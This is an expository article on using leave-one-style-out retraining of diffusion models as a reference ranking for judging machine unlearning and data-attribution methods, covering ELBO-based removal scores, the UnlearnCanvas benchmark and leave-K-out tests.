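# Judging machine unlearning against leave-one-artist-out retraining: what the gold ranking is and what it measures

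## Unlearning, influence and why retraining serves as the reference

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. In a typical case, a company trains an image generator on the work of many artists, one artist withdraws, and engineers adjust the finished model to remove what it learned from that artist's pictures. Looking at a few outputs reveals little about whether this worked, because nobody knows offhand what the generator would have produced without the artist. Some of what looks like the artist's style may come from imitators or contemporaries whose work is still in the data.

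The most direct check is to train the same generator again without the artist. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) used this kind of retraining to test rankings of styles. They retrained a generator several times, leaving out one style each time. For each image the original generator had made, they ranked the styles by how much worse the model accounted for the image when retrained without that style. They then checked whether models put through an unlearning procedure, which takes much less compute, gave the same ranking.

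Their groups were styles, and a style is not the same unit as an artist. The images came from *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark that Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built from 400 stock photographs, 20 for each of 20 subjects such as dogs, towers and waterfalls. They used Fotor, a commercial image-editing service, to render every photograph in 60 preset styles. Some of the presets have art-historical names (Cubism, Byzantine), while others are called Bricks, Crypto Punks or Cold Warm. An artist's work changes over the years and overlaps with the work of others, whereas a preset treats every photograph in much the same way.

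Zhang and colleagues wanted that uniformity because it makes the benchmark much easier to score than real art would be. When they fine-tuned a generator on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, a style classifier recognised the intended style in only 56.7% of the generated images, compared with 98% for UnlearnCanvas. But the uniformity also makes the benchmark an imperfect stand-in for the work of the artist who withdraws.

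### How a diffusion model learns

The generators in question are text-to-image diffusion models, of which Stable Diffusion is the best-known example. Such a model learns one skill: given a noisy picture, it estimates the noise. In the standard account, which Murata and colleagues follow, a training step begins with an image x₀ and its caption c. The training program picks a time step t at random, draws random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

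xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε, where σₜ² = 1 − ᾱₜ

The number ᾱₜ shrinks as t grows. At small t the mixture is a slightly grainy picture, and at the largest t it is practically pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the time step and the caption, and returns a guess ε̂ at the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that guess:

loss = average of ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε‖² over training images, time steps and noise draws

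The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed encoding of the image instead of on the pixels.

Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the picture underneath, which the network does by drawing on its training pictures. A network trained on many dotted images will make better guesses about a half-hidden dotted image than one that was not, so its errors on a picture carry some information about its training data. Summing these errors over the time steps, with suitable weights, yields the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to the picture. The ranking test computes its scores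 from the ELBO.

Because the loss is an average over training images, leaving an artist out means dropping that artist's terms and minimising what remains. Nobody can subtract one artist's contribution from a trained network, because every training step adjusts the same weights. Each update also depends on all the updates before it, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019).

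### Exact and approximate unlearning

In the unlearning literature, the forget set is the training data to remove, and the retain set is the rest. When data is removed one artist at a time, the forget set is that artist's pictures.

The idea of unlearning goes back to Cao and Yang in 2015. According to the short history in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026), their goal was already a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. Privacy law supplied much of the early motivation. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from UK Biobank, which holds medical and genetic records from half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data. Thousands of machine-learning classifiers had trained on those records.

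Ginart and colleagues defined the requirement precisely. Let A(D) be the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, and let D₋ᵢ be the dataset without item i. A deletion procedure is exact if, for every dataset and every item, the model it returns has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ). The definition compares distributions because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the images differ from run to run, so even two retrainings on identical data produce different networks. Bourtoule and colleagues adopted essentially the same definition and pointed out that inspecting the weights cannot show whether an item was removed, since different datasets can produce the same weights and the same dataset can produce different ones. The evidence has to come from the training procedure. If the developer retrains from scratch without the data and keeps all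 other settings the same, the data cannot have influenced the result.

Retraining always satisfies the definition, and Ginart and colleagues' only objection to it was the computation it takes. Some exact methods reduce that computation by planning ahead. SISA, from Bourtoule and colleagues, splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a deletion request requires retraining on only one shard. On a simple dataset of purchases, it handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On the harder ImageNet task, with 39 requests, it was only 1.36 times faster and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from a pretrained network recovered most of that loss. SISA also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't help someone who already has a large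 image generator and a request to remove an artist from it.

For such models the practical option is approximate unlearning, which briefly fine-tunes a copy of the finished model, hoping to bring it close to what retraining would have produced. *Position* (2026) states the usual requirement that the unlearned model lie within a chosen tolerance of the retrained one, under an explicit measure of distance. Proofs of closeness are rare for deep networks. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, note that researchers can usually judge approximate methods only by experiment, and they call retraining the "gold-standard" solution, though typically infeasible. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) still describes full retraining as the direct reference for exact unlearning. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware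 Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, explain that retraining has this status because a model trained only on the retain set is by definition free of the forget set's influence, but they dispute that it is the right target.

This reference is less demanding than people often assume. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes whose forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles if plenty of others remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. A faithful unlearned model should do the same. Likewise, a generator that has correctly unlearned a painter may still produce pictures very like the painter's if it can learn how from the retain set.

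Much of the work on image generators has a different aim. Zhang and colleagues describe unlearning for diffusion models as preventing the model from generating an unwanted concept on request, which researchers also call concept erasing. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything the examples stand for. The two goals coincide when the forget set holds every example of the concept in the training data. This is very nearly true in UnlearnCanvas, where the forget set includes all 400 pictures with a given style label. The goals differ for a real artist whose admirers' work is also in the data, and retraining without the artist's own pictures is then the reference for untraining only. Below, "unlearning" has the meaning defined by retraining, which is the one that matters for the ranking test.

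### Influence as a what-if question

The other half of the test comes from data attribution, the study of which training data shaped a given output. It defines influence counterfactually, as how the model's behavior would change if a piece of data had been absent from training. Determining this requires training one model with the data and another without it, then measuring how differently they behave.

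The piece of data can be a single image or a group, such as all the pictures in one style. Most attribution methods score single images. Many descend from influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that avoids retraining. An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example counted very slightly less, and extrapolates linearly to removing it. In the standard version, the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members.

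Adding up the influences of single images can understate their combined influence when the images resemble one another. Suppose a style consists of 400 near-identical pictures. A model trained without one of them still learns practically the same thing from the other 399, so each picture's influence is close to zero, and the 400 influences may add up to very little. Yet a model trained without all 400 does not learn the style. The sum would mislead even if every single-image influence were measured perfectly. Because UnlearnCanvas styles are so uniform, this redundancy is probably strong there.

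*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) gives a formula for the effect of deleting a group, averaged over random training subsets. The effect equals a multiple of the members' summed individual influences, minus a correction for every pair, triple and larger combination of members. The paper also proves that the group effect can be exponentially larger than the sum.

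Members can also pull in opposite directions. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that a group estimate near zero may mean that every member matters little, or that some members help and others hurt in equal measure. Cancellation does not by itself make the total wrong. But in their experiments on small image classifiers, the estimate tended to be less accurate for groups whose members differed more. (They measured accuracy against a mathematical stand-in for retraining, not against retraining itself.)

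This may matter less than the theory suggests if one wants only the order of the groups and not the exact sizes of their effects. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained without each group. The summed estimates were often far too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Murata and colleagues cite this study as showing that summed scores often fail to capture group interactions, which is a harsher reading than its results support. However, all the models in the study were logistic regressions, which are far simpler than an image generator, and Koh and colleagues showed that the good ordering need not hold in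 general.

For diffusion models the evidence is mixed. Murata and colleagues tested an attribution method called DAS on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and horses. They averaged its single-image scores within each class, which gives the same order as summing when classes are of equal size. The top class matched the top class according to retraining for 71.6% of the generated images. Their own method, which unlearns a whole class at a time, matched for 72.7%, so aggregating single-image scores was almost as accurate.

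On UnlearnCanvas, a single-image method by Wang and colleagues (2024) ranked the correct style first for 4.7% of the images, against 45.6% for group unlearning. This gap shouldn't be attributed entirely to the summing. Unlike DAS, Wang and colleagues' method unlearns the generated image and checks which training images the model then does worse on, and Murata and colleagues ran it on only 20 of the 400 pictures in each style. A DAS result for styles would have been a more informative comparison, but they don't report one.

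### Where the two ideas meet

Unlearning and group influence both depend on a model trained without the group. Training one such model for each group is called leave-one-group-out retraining, or leave-one-artist-out when the groups are artists. With N groups, it takes N + 1 training runs, including one for the full model trained on all the data. For any generated image under study (the query image), the retrained models yield a ranking of the artists' styles, called the gold ranking. If an unlearning method imitates retraining, unlearning a style should weaken the model's fit to the query image about as much as retraining without that style does, and the styles should come out in about the same order. If the orders differ by more than the randomness of training can explain, the method has failed to imitate retraining in some respect, at least for that image. A matching order is weaker evidence,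 because two models can produce the same ranking and still differ in many other ways.

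## Training the reference models, one for each removed style

Murata and colleagues trained two sets of reference models. They left one object class out of the training data for each CIFAR-10 model, and one style out of the data for each UnlearnCanvas model. Only the UnlearnCanvas models are relevant to artistic style, but CIFAR-10 is the cleaner experiment because its models were trained from scratch.

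| | CIFAR-10 | UnlearnCanvas |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in the data | 10 classes of 5,000 photographs | 60 styles of 400 pictures |
| Retrained models | 10, one per class | 16, for 16 of the 60 styles |
| Starting weights | random | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Training | 2,400 epochs, batches of 256 | 10,000 steps, batches of 32 |
| Data missing from each model | 10% | 1.7% |
| Preparation time on one H100 processor | 206 h 52 min | 43 h 15 min |

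### CIFAR-10: ten models from scratch

The CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. Murata and colleagues used no captions or class labels, so the generator turns starting noise into a picture of any kind, and a user can't choose which. For each class in turn, they gave the network random weights and trained it on the other nine classes for 2,400 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data. The model trained without horses has no information about them beyond what they share with deer, dogs and the other classes.

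An epoch on ten classes contains 50,000 images, and an epoch on nine contains 45,000. Over the same number of epochs, the full model would go through 11% more weight updates than the others, and some of its advantage on a generated image might come from this extra training. To keep the comparison fair, Murata and colleagues had the full model skip one randomly chosen class in every epoch, which they call exposure matching. All eleven models then went through about 420,000 updates each.

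The retrained models get the same number of updates as the full model, but they train on each picture more often. A retrained model processes each of its pictures in all 2,400 epochs, whereas the full model processes each picture in about 2,160. No schedule can equalise both the number of updates and the number of times each picture is used, because a retrained model has fewer pictures. For a generated picture of a ship, the extra training on the remaining classes should make the removal of trucks, frogs or any other class look a little less harmful than it is. This bias is about the same for all nine other classes, so it probably has little effect on their order.

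Both designs assume that every picture belongs to exactly one group, which is often untrue of art collections with misattributed works. To test the effect of such errors, Murata and colleagues moved 250 pictures from each class into other classes' groups and retrained another set of models on the altered groups. The attribution methods they tested then agreed with retraining on the top class 3 to 6 percentage points less often. Mislabeling 5% of the pictures therefore reduces agreement noticeably but not severely, at least for groups as distinct as these.

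### UnlearnCanvas: sixteen models, each missing a style

Zhang and colleagues built UnlearnCanvas to evaluate concept erasing, which doesn't require retrained models. In their procedure, a developer fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the dataset and erases a style. A classifier then checks whether the style still appears on request and whether the model can still produce the other styles and subjects. Murata and colleagues reused the pictures and added the retraining.

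The dataset suits this use because removing a style removes no subject matter. A model trained without the Crayon style still trains on all 400 underlying photographs in 59 other styles. Real artists' styles and subjects are linked. A model trained without Monet would lose many water lilies along with the brushwork, so its poorer fit to a generated image of a pond could be due to the missing subject or the missing style.

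To save computation, Murata and colleagues removed only the first 16 styles in alphabetical order, from Abstractionism to Defoliation. Zhang and colleagues' lists show that UnlearnCanvas includes presets named after Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, but these come later in the alphabet, so no retrained model leaves out even an imitation of a named artist's style. "Leave-one-artist-out" therefore describes the test's intended use better than the experiment. The full model was trained on all 60 styles, but only these 16 can appear in the gold ranking, so the ranking can't show when a generated image owes most to one of the other 44.

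The full model and the 16 retrained models start from the same public version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and train for 10,000 steps with identical settings. The fixed number of steps gives every model the same number of updates, so exposure matching needs no skipping here. Each picture comes up about 13 times in the full model's training and only slightly more often in a retrained model's. Training changes only the network that estimates noise. The text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, and the component that compresses images stay as released.

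### Captions without style names

Zhang and colleagues used captions like "An image of Dogs in Cubism style". Murata and colleagues thought such captions unsuitable for attribution. The captions give the style's name but almost nothing about its look, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned visual features or only associated a label with certain pictures. Murata's group replaced the style names with descriptions, in three steps.

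First, they gave sample pictures from each style to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and had it list visual traits while ignoring the subject. They then scored each descriptor d for each style s:

score(d, s) = freq(d, s) / √support(d)

Here freq is how often the descriptor occurs within the style, and support is the number of styles in which it is reasonably common. A descriptor that occurs 30 times in a style scores 30 if no other style has it, but only 10 if nine styles share it. Finally, they kept the five highest-scoring descriptors for each style and put three of them, drawn at random, into each training caption. One caption for Abstractionism reads "A depiction of Architectures, artistic style featuring vertical, energetic, impasto". (Impasto is thickly applied paint.)

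The prompts for the query images use the same descriptors in a different sentence and a shuffled order, so that a model can't succeed by repeating a memorised caption. The corresponding prompt is "An artwork of Architectures, with energetic, impasto, vertical".

Many descriptors belong to more than one style, so removing a style from the training data doesn't remove all of its vocabulary. "Energetic" describes both Abstractionism and Crayon, "watercolor effect" describes both Blue Blooming and Cold Warm, and "warm" describes both Dadaism and Defoliation. A model trained without Abstractionism still learns "energetic" from the Crayon captions, though it may depict the word differently than the full model does. Some descriptors also fit their style loosely. The published examples for Byzantine are "crumpled paper", "monochromatic background" and "subdued". Murata and colleagues note that some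 query images mix several styles as a result. This makes ranking harder but perhaps more realistic, since an image that obviously came from one style would hardly need a ranking.

### What the training cost

The CIFAR-10 models each took roughly 20 hours to train on an H100, a high-end data-centre processor, and the style models took less than three. Stable Diffusion is a much larger network, but fine-tuning it took only 10,000 updates, compared with 420,000 for CIFAR-10.

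These training times are short by the standards of the field, but the total grows in proportion to the number of groups. At the same rate, models for all 60 styles would take about 160 hours, and models for a thousand artists would take one processor 16 weeks. Those estimates assume fine-tuning. Almost no one could train Stable Diffusion from scratch once for every artist, so Murata and colleagues fine-tuned instead, and this compromise affects what the gold ranking means more than any other.

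### What the public checkpoint leaves in place

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already been trained on a huge collection of captioned web images. Fine-tuning it without a style excludes that style from only the last stage of training, so all 17 runs start with whatever the network learned about similar pictures during pretraining. Murata and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the style models as a practical "fine-tuning LOGO" (leave-one-group-out) proxy and defend the choice as standard practice with large pretrained models.

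In one sense the models meet the definition of exact removal. If the training procedure is "fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5" and the dataset is UnlearnCanvas, then a retrained model is what that procedure produces without the style. The 400 removed pictures were almost certainly not in the pretraining data either, since Zhang and colleagues published them well after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out.

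The model retrained without Cubism has still seen cubist paintings, because the large web collection used for pretraining contains many of them, as well as many Byzantine mosaics, cartoons and crayon drawings. It may also contain other people's photographs run through the same Fotor presets. Leaving the style's name out of the prompts helps a little, because the word "cubism" then can't call up what the model learned to associate with it in pretraining. But "watercolor", "impasto" and "psychedelic" are ordinary words that the checkpoint could already illustrate.

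This probably affects the order of the styles as well as the size of their effects. Suppose that Cartoon and Dapple, a preset full of coloured dots, contributed equally to a generated image during fine-tuning. If the checkpoint could already draw cartoons but not Dapple's dots, removing Cartoon would do little damage, and Dapple would rank higher. If the models had been trained from scratch, the two might have tied. The size of this effect is unknown. Measuring how well the original checkpoint accounts for the query images before any fine-tuning would take little compute. If it did nearly as well as the full model, there would be little left to measure with the style models. Murata and colleagues don't report this check.

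How much the compromise matters depends on where the artist's work entered the model. Suppose a company licenses pictures from 60 illustrators, fine-tunes a public model on them, and one illustrator withdraws. If that illustrator's work was not in the public model's training data, retraining from the checkpoint is the right reference. It is the wrong reference for a well-known painter whose work was in the pretraining data, because removing the painter from the fine-tuning data might change almost nothing. The painter would then come out near the bottom of the gold ranking because the network had already made heavy use of the paintings in pretraining.

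The CIFAR-10 models do not have this problem, but they have no styles or prompts. Murata and colleagues did not remove an artistic style from all of a model's training in either experiment.

### Leave-K-out tests

Researchers also use retraining to test a list of images instead of a group. They use an attribution method to find the K training images with the highest estimated influence on one generated image. They then delete those images, retrain, and check how much the output changes. If the list was good, the new model should fail to reproduce the generated image.

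The check relies on seed consistency, which means that two diffusion models trained separately on the same data turn the same starting noise and prompt into nearly the same picture. Without this consistency, a changed picture would be no evidence that the deleted images mattered.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, ran a version of this test on MSCOCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They deleted 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photographs at a time, at most 3.4% of the data. For each of 110 generated images, they trained a separate model for each attribution method. Training one model took about 16 hours, and the MSCOCO experiments took about 77,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained the noise-estimating network from scratch but used the existing text encoder and image compressor from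 Stable Diffusion 2.

Deleting 500 photographs chosen by the paper's own method raised the training loss on the generated image by 0.0056, about as much as deleting 57,500 photographs at random. Choosing the 500 by visual resemblance, using an image-recognition network called DINO, had the same effect as about 44,300 random deletions. The paper's method therefore finds photographs that matter far more than most, but resemblance alone achieves much of the same effect.

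They also checked whether the damage was specific to the target image. When they deleted 4,000 photographs, the target images changed by 0.060 on average (in mean squared error), compared with 0.041 for images of unrelated subjects. The unrelated images also changed by 0.041 when they deleted only 500.

When Wang and colleagues retrained without randomly chosen photographs, the loss on the generated image rose by 0.0035 whether they had deleted 500 or 4,000. Since the number made no difference, most of this rise probably comes from retraining itself, because the original model generated the image and any other model will fit it slightly worse. Murata and colleagues' query images also come from their full model, so every style's result may include a similar increase. This would affect all the styles about equally and so would not change their order. But Murata and colleagues take a positive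 result to indicate that the style contributed to the image, and a small positive result may reflect only the change of model.

In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of retraining by testing 20 generated images at once. They deleted the 2% of the training data that a method rated most influential for each image, at most 40% in total, and trained one model from scratch on the remainder. They did this six times with different starting weights and seeds, for a total of 120 generated images per method. They used CIFAR-10, MSCOCO and ArtBench10, a collection of real artworks in ten styles.

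They compared the regenerated images with those from models trained after random deletion. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that an image changes more after the chosen deletion than after a random one, so 0.5 means the method's list was no better than chance. Their own method, MUCS, averaged 0.897 on CIFAR-10, 0.843 on ArtBench10 and 0.757 on MSCOCO. DAS, the single-image method that did well in Murata and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, reached 0.786, 0.762 and 0.715.

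Wang and colleagues' method, which had raised the loss more than any rival in their own test, scored between 0.51 and 0.55. Serrà and colleagues suggest that its settings, which they tuned on CIFAR-10 only, may be hard to choose. Pooling the lists may also have put the method at a disadvantage. Its lists for different images shared 26% to 40% of their entries, compared with 2% expected by chance. Twenty overlapping lists delete less data than 20 random ones, so the method had to beat a baseline that removed more. The results of leave-K-out tests evidently depend a good deal on how researchers set them up.

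Serrà and colleagues also found that when they removed 40% of the training data at random and retrained from scratch, the same seeds produced images very similar to the originals. Most CIFAR-10 images scored between 0.8 and 1 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical. When they used MUCS to choose the deletions, the scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9.

A style model lacks only 1.7% of the fine-tuning data, so this evidence suggests that if it accounts for an image much worse than the full model does, the smaller amount of data is unlikely to be the reason. The evidence also suggests that many removals will have effects too small to rank with confidence. However, it comes from images of 32 or 64 pixels a side and may not carry over to larger generators.

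### What each design can test

Leave-one-group-out retraining fixes the groups in advance, so the same models can be used to test every attribution method on every generated image. Murata and colleagues used their 16 style models to judge three methods on 320 images. In a leave-K-out test, the deletions depend on the method being tested, so each new method requires new models.

Retraining without each fixed group in turn also gives a complete ranking of the groups. If a method puts the most influential style in fifth place, the gold ranking shows the mistake. A leave-K-out test can show that removing one list of images damages the model more than removing another, but not that a still better list existed. Serrà and colleagues call leave-K-out the only reliable way to assess attribution methods for diffusion models. They base this on the faults of human visual judgement, a popular statistical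 score and toy problems, and don't compare leave-K-out with retraining by group. They may well be right for single images, because a complete gold ranking of CIFAR-10's photographs would take 50,000 retrainings.

Leave-K-out has an advantage over leave-one-out when groups overlap in content. Removing only a painter who has many imitators may change the model little. Leave-K-out can remove the painter and the imitators together, which may show that the model depended heavily on their shared style. It would not show how much of that dependence was on the painter, which someone dividing royalties would want to know.

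Only the group design provides a direct comparison for judging unlearning. Researchers can compare a model that has unlearned Cubism with one trained without it, on any image. Wang and colleagues and Serrà and colleagues also use unlearning, but they unlearn the generated image, so none of their retrained models is a counterpart to the unlearned one. A high score in their tests supports the list of images but does not show whether the unlearning resembled retraining.

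The leave-K-out studies show that training from scratch is practical for small generators, including generators of art. Serrà and colleagues trained their models on ArtBench10 at 64 by 64 pixels. Training ten more such models, each without a different one of the ten styles, would give a gold ranking for real artworks that doesn't rely on a pretrained image generator. Neither they nor Murata and colleagues report training these ten models.

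## From retrained models to a ranking of styles

To rank the styles for a query image, Murata and colleagues use the ELBO to score how well each model accounts for that image. The ELBO needs only the noise estimates that the network already produces. The log-probability of the image x₀ given its prompt c would be the natural score, but it takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model. Such a model makes an image through a long chain of noisier ones, and very many chains could end in the same image.

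### The evidence lower bound

Let x₁, …, x_T be increasingly noisy versions of x₀, let q be the fixed procedure that adds the noise, and let p_θ be the model with weights θ. Then

ELBO(x₀; θ) = average over q of [ log p_θ(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) − log q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀) ]

In a text-to-image model, the prompt c is an extra input to p_θ throughout. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) derives the exact relation to the log-probability:

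log p_θ(x₀) = ELBO(x₀; θ) + gap

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is never negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound. Here the two distributions are q's distribution over the noisy chains it produces from x₀ and the model's distribution over the chains that could have led to x₀.

To compute the ELBO, one splits it up by time step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) divides its negative into three parts. One part compares the noisiest picture with pure noise. It involves no trained weights, so it is the same for every model. Another part covers the last step, from x₁ to the finished picture. The rest is a sum of KL divergences, one for each remaining step. Each of these compares two predictions of the slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁. The reference prediction uses both xₜ and the finished image, while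 the model's prediction uses only xₜ and the prompt. Both are Gaussian distributions, and if they have the same variance, the divergence reduces to the squared error from the training loss, multiplied by a weight:

KLₜ = wₜ · ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε‖², averaged over the noise ε

The usual training loss leaves out the weights wₜ, but the ELBO keeps them, and they are largest where there is least noise. With Stable Diffusion 1.5's standard settings, step 10 has more than ten times the weight of step 500. Serrà and colleagues note that the noisiest steps settle a picture's layout and overall colours, while the least noisy ones add only small details and textures. The ELBO therefore gives fine texture more weight than training does. That probably suits a style like Crayon, but it may understate a style that mainly changes the colours.

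### The removal score

The removal score for a style k is the query image's ELBO under the full model minus its ELBO under the model retrained without k:

score(k) = ELBO(x₀ | c; full model) − ELBO(x₀ | c; model without k)

The parts that don't depend on the trained weights cancel. Apart from the last step, what remains is

score(k) = sum over t of wₜ · ( ‖ε̂₋ₖ − ε‖² − ‖ε̂_full − ε‖² )

where ε̂₋ₖ is the noise estimate of the model without k. The removal score is thus the extra error, suitably weighted, that the network makes on this image for want of the style. For Stable Diffusion, Murata and colleagues compute it on the compressed encoding of the image. They leave out the component that turns the encoding back into pixels, which is harmless because all the models share it.

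A positive score means the full model fits the image better than the retrained model. This suggests the style contributed to the image, although a small positive score may reflect only the change of model. Murata and colleagues take a score near or below zero to indicate little influence.

A negative score means the model does better on the image when trained without the style. This could happen by chance, or because the other styles get slightly more training. It seems to be uncommon when researchers remove a lot of data. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, retrained models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and found that the loss on a generated image nearly always rose. Their half-data models also went through half as many updates, which may explain some of the rise. Removing one style takes away far less data,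 so the effect should be smaller and negative scores more common.

### Computing the scores for one image

Murata and colleagues generated 20 query images from the prompts for each of the 16 styles and scored each image as follows:

1. Choose 100 time steps, evenly spaced between 10 and 999.
2. At each step, draw random noise once and mix it with the image.
3. Give this same mixture, with the original prompt, to the full model and to all 16 retrained models.
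4. Compute the KL divergence for each model at each step, and add up each model's 100 divergences. The negative of this sum serves as the model's ELBO.
5. Subtract each retrained model's ELBO from the full model's, and sort the styles from the highest score to the lowest.

This takes 1,700 network evaluations per image, or about half a minute on one H100. The sum covers only every tenth step and skips the first nine, so it is not a complete ELBO. The omissions are the same for every model, but they could affect the ranking if two styles differ mainly in the finest detail.

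Reusing the noise in step 3 is important because the error of a noise estimate depends heavily on the noise drawn. If each model received different noise, this variation could easily hide the difference between two models whose predictions are almost the same. Serrà and colleagues measured this effect on their own attribution method, which also compares the losses of two models. On MSCOCO, switching to separate noise draws lowered its average AUC from 0.757 to about 0.61, removing more than half of its advantage over random guessing.

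Even with shared noise, one draw per step is a small sample. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) classifies a picture by comparing its ELBO under different prompts, and reports that an accurate estimate takes many samples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 5,000 draws to measure the ELBO of an image under their retrained models. Differences between models need fewer draws than the ELBOs themselves, because much of the error cancels. But when two styles have close scores, new draws might reverse their order. Repeating the scoring with new noise would take little compute, since it requires no retraining, but Murata and colleagues don't report doing so.

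Serrà and colleagues divide the difference between the losses at each time step by the sum of the two losses, so a change of 0.1 counts for more when the losses are small. Their method was 5.7% less accurate with plain subtraction. It compares many different training images, whose losses vary widely, whereas the removal scores for a query image all concern that one image. For ranking styles, dividing would mostly change how much each time step counts, which could still change the order.

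### An example with four styles

The following numbers are invented. Suppose only four styles are under study and the full model gives a query image an ELBO of −1000.

| Model | ELBO of the image | Removal score | Place in the gold ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −1000 | | |
| Without Cubism | −1040 | 40 | 1 |
| Without Dadaism | −1012 | 12 | 2 |
| Without Crayon | −1001 | 1 | 3 |
| Without Bricks | −998 | −2 | 4 |

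The gold ranking for this image is Cubism, Dadaism, Crayon, Bricks. The order of the first two looks reliable. It is less clear that Crayon mattered more than Bricks, because their scores are close together on either side of zero, and retraining the same models with different random seeds might reverse their order.

It is hard to say whether 40 is a large score. ELBOs are on a logarithmic scale, so if these were complete ELBOs in natural-log units, and each fell short of its model's true log-likelihood by the same amount, the full model would give the image about 2 × 10¹⁷ times the probability density that the model without Cubism gives it. This ratio is a poor guide to how different the models' pictures would look, because a slight disadvantage throughout the picture adds up to an enormous ratio. Stable Diffusion encodes a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as 16,384 numbers, and a difference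 of 40 spread over them is about 0.002 each.

### Accounting for an image and generating it

The removal score measures how well a model accounts for an existing picture, not whether the retrained model would still produce it, which is often what people want to know. In a copyright case, for example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues say one might ask whether removing certain works would make the model much less likely to generate a particular image. They treat the ELBO as a stand-in for that probability and consider finding better stand-ins an open problem.

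Probability density is a poor guide to what a generator produces. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampling procedure that steers a diffusion model towards its most probable images. It produced blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never returned such images in practice, despite their much higher probability density. On a set of face photographs, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), the highest-likelihood images among 12,000 generated were simple pictures on clean backgrounds, and not necessarily good ones.

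Murata and colleagues compare the ELBOs of different models on the same image, so most of the effect of the image's simplicity cancels. That effect would be a serious problem if they compared the ELBOs of different images. The order of the styles for one image is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison of scores between images. For example, a score of 40 on a crowded street scene may not represent the same amount of influence as a score of 40 on a plain vase.

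Murata and colleagues made the style images with guidance, a technique commonly used in image generators to exaggerate the prompt's effect at every denoising step, but the ELBO describes the model without guidance. Removing a style might therefore change what users get by more or less than its score suggests.

The score also depends on the prompt. Murata and colleagues point out that removing a style from the training data also removes its captions. For example, the prompt "An artwork of Birds, with circular motifs, multicolored dots, speckled" uses descriptors from Dapple. The model retrained without Dapple was trained on fewer dotted images and fewer captions with those words. Either could cause its extra error on an image made from that prompt, and the removal score doesn't distinguish them. Scoring the images again with an empty prompt would give some idea of how much the words matter.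 The CIFAR-10 models use no prompts, so they don't have this problem.

One can test whether a retrained model would still generate the image by starting it from the same noise and looking at the result, as in a leave-K-out test. Murata and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 models trained without cars or without horses, but they used the regenerated images only as examples, not to rank anything. A ranking by how much the picture changes might well differ from a ranking by removal score. A retrained model could fit the original picture slightly worse at every step and still produce one that looks the same, or a small difference early in generation could lead to a different picture.

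### What sorting discards

The gold ranking keeps the order of the scores but not their sizes. Suppose a second image in the invented example has scores of 0.40, 0.12, 0.01 and −0.02 for the same four styles. Its gold ranking is again Cubism, Dadaism, Crayon, Bricks. Cubism is again the "most influential" style, although removing it made almost no difference, because sorting always puts some style first. An attribution method therefore gets the same credit for picking Cubism, or the same penalty for picking Dadaism, on both images.

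Near-zero scores are a realistic possibility. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on separate subsets of the data and compared the ELBO of the same generated images under each model. Once the subsets were large enough, an image's ELBO was practically the same under every model. The ELBO also seemed to level off at smaller training sets than the training loss did, so it may be the less sensitive measure. But the subsets were random, and each still contained every kind of picture. Removing a whole style should have a larger effect, at least on images that resemble that style.

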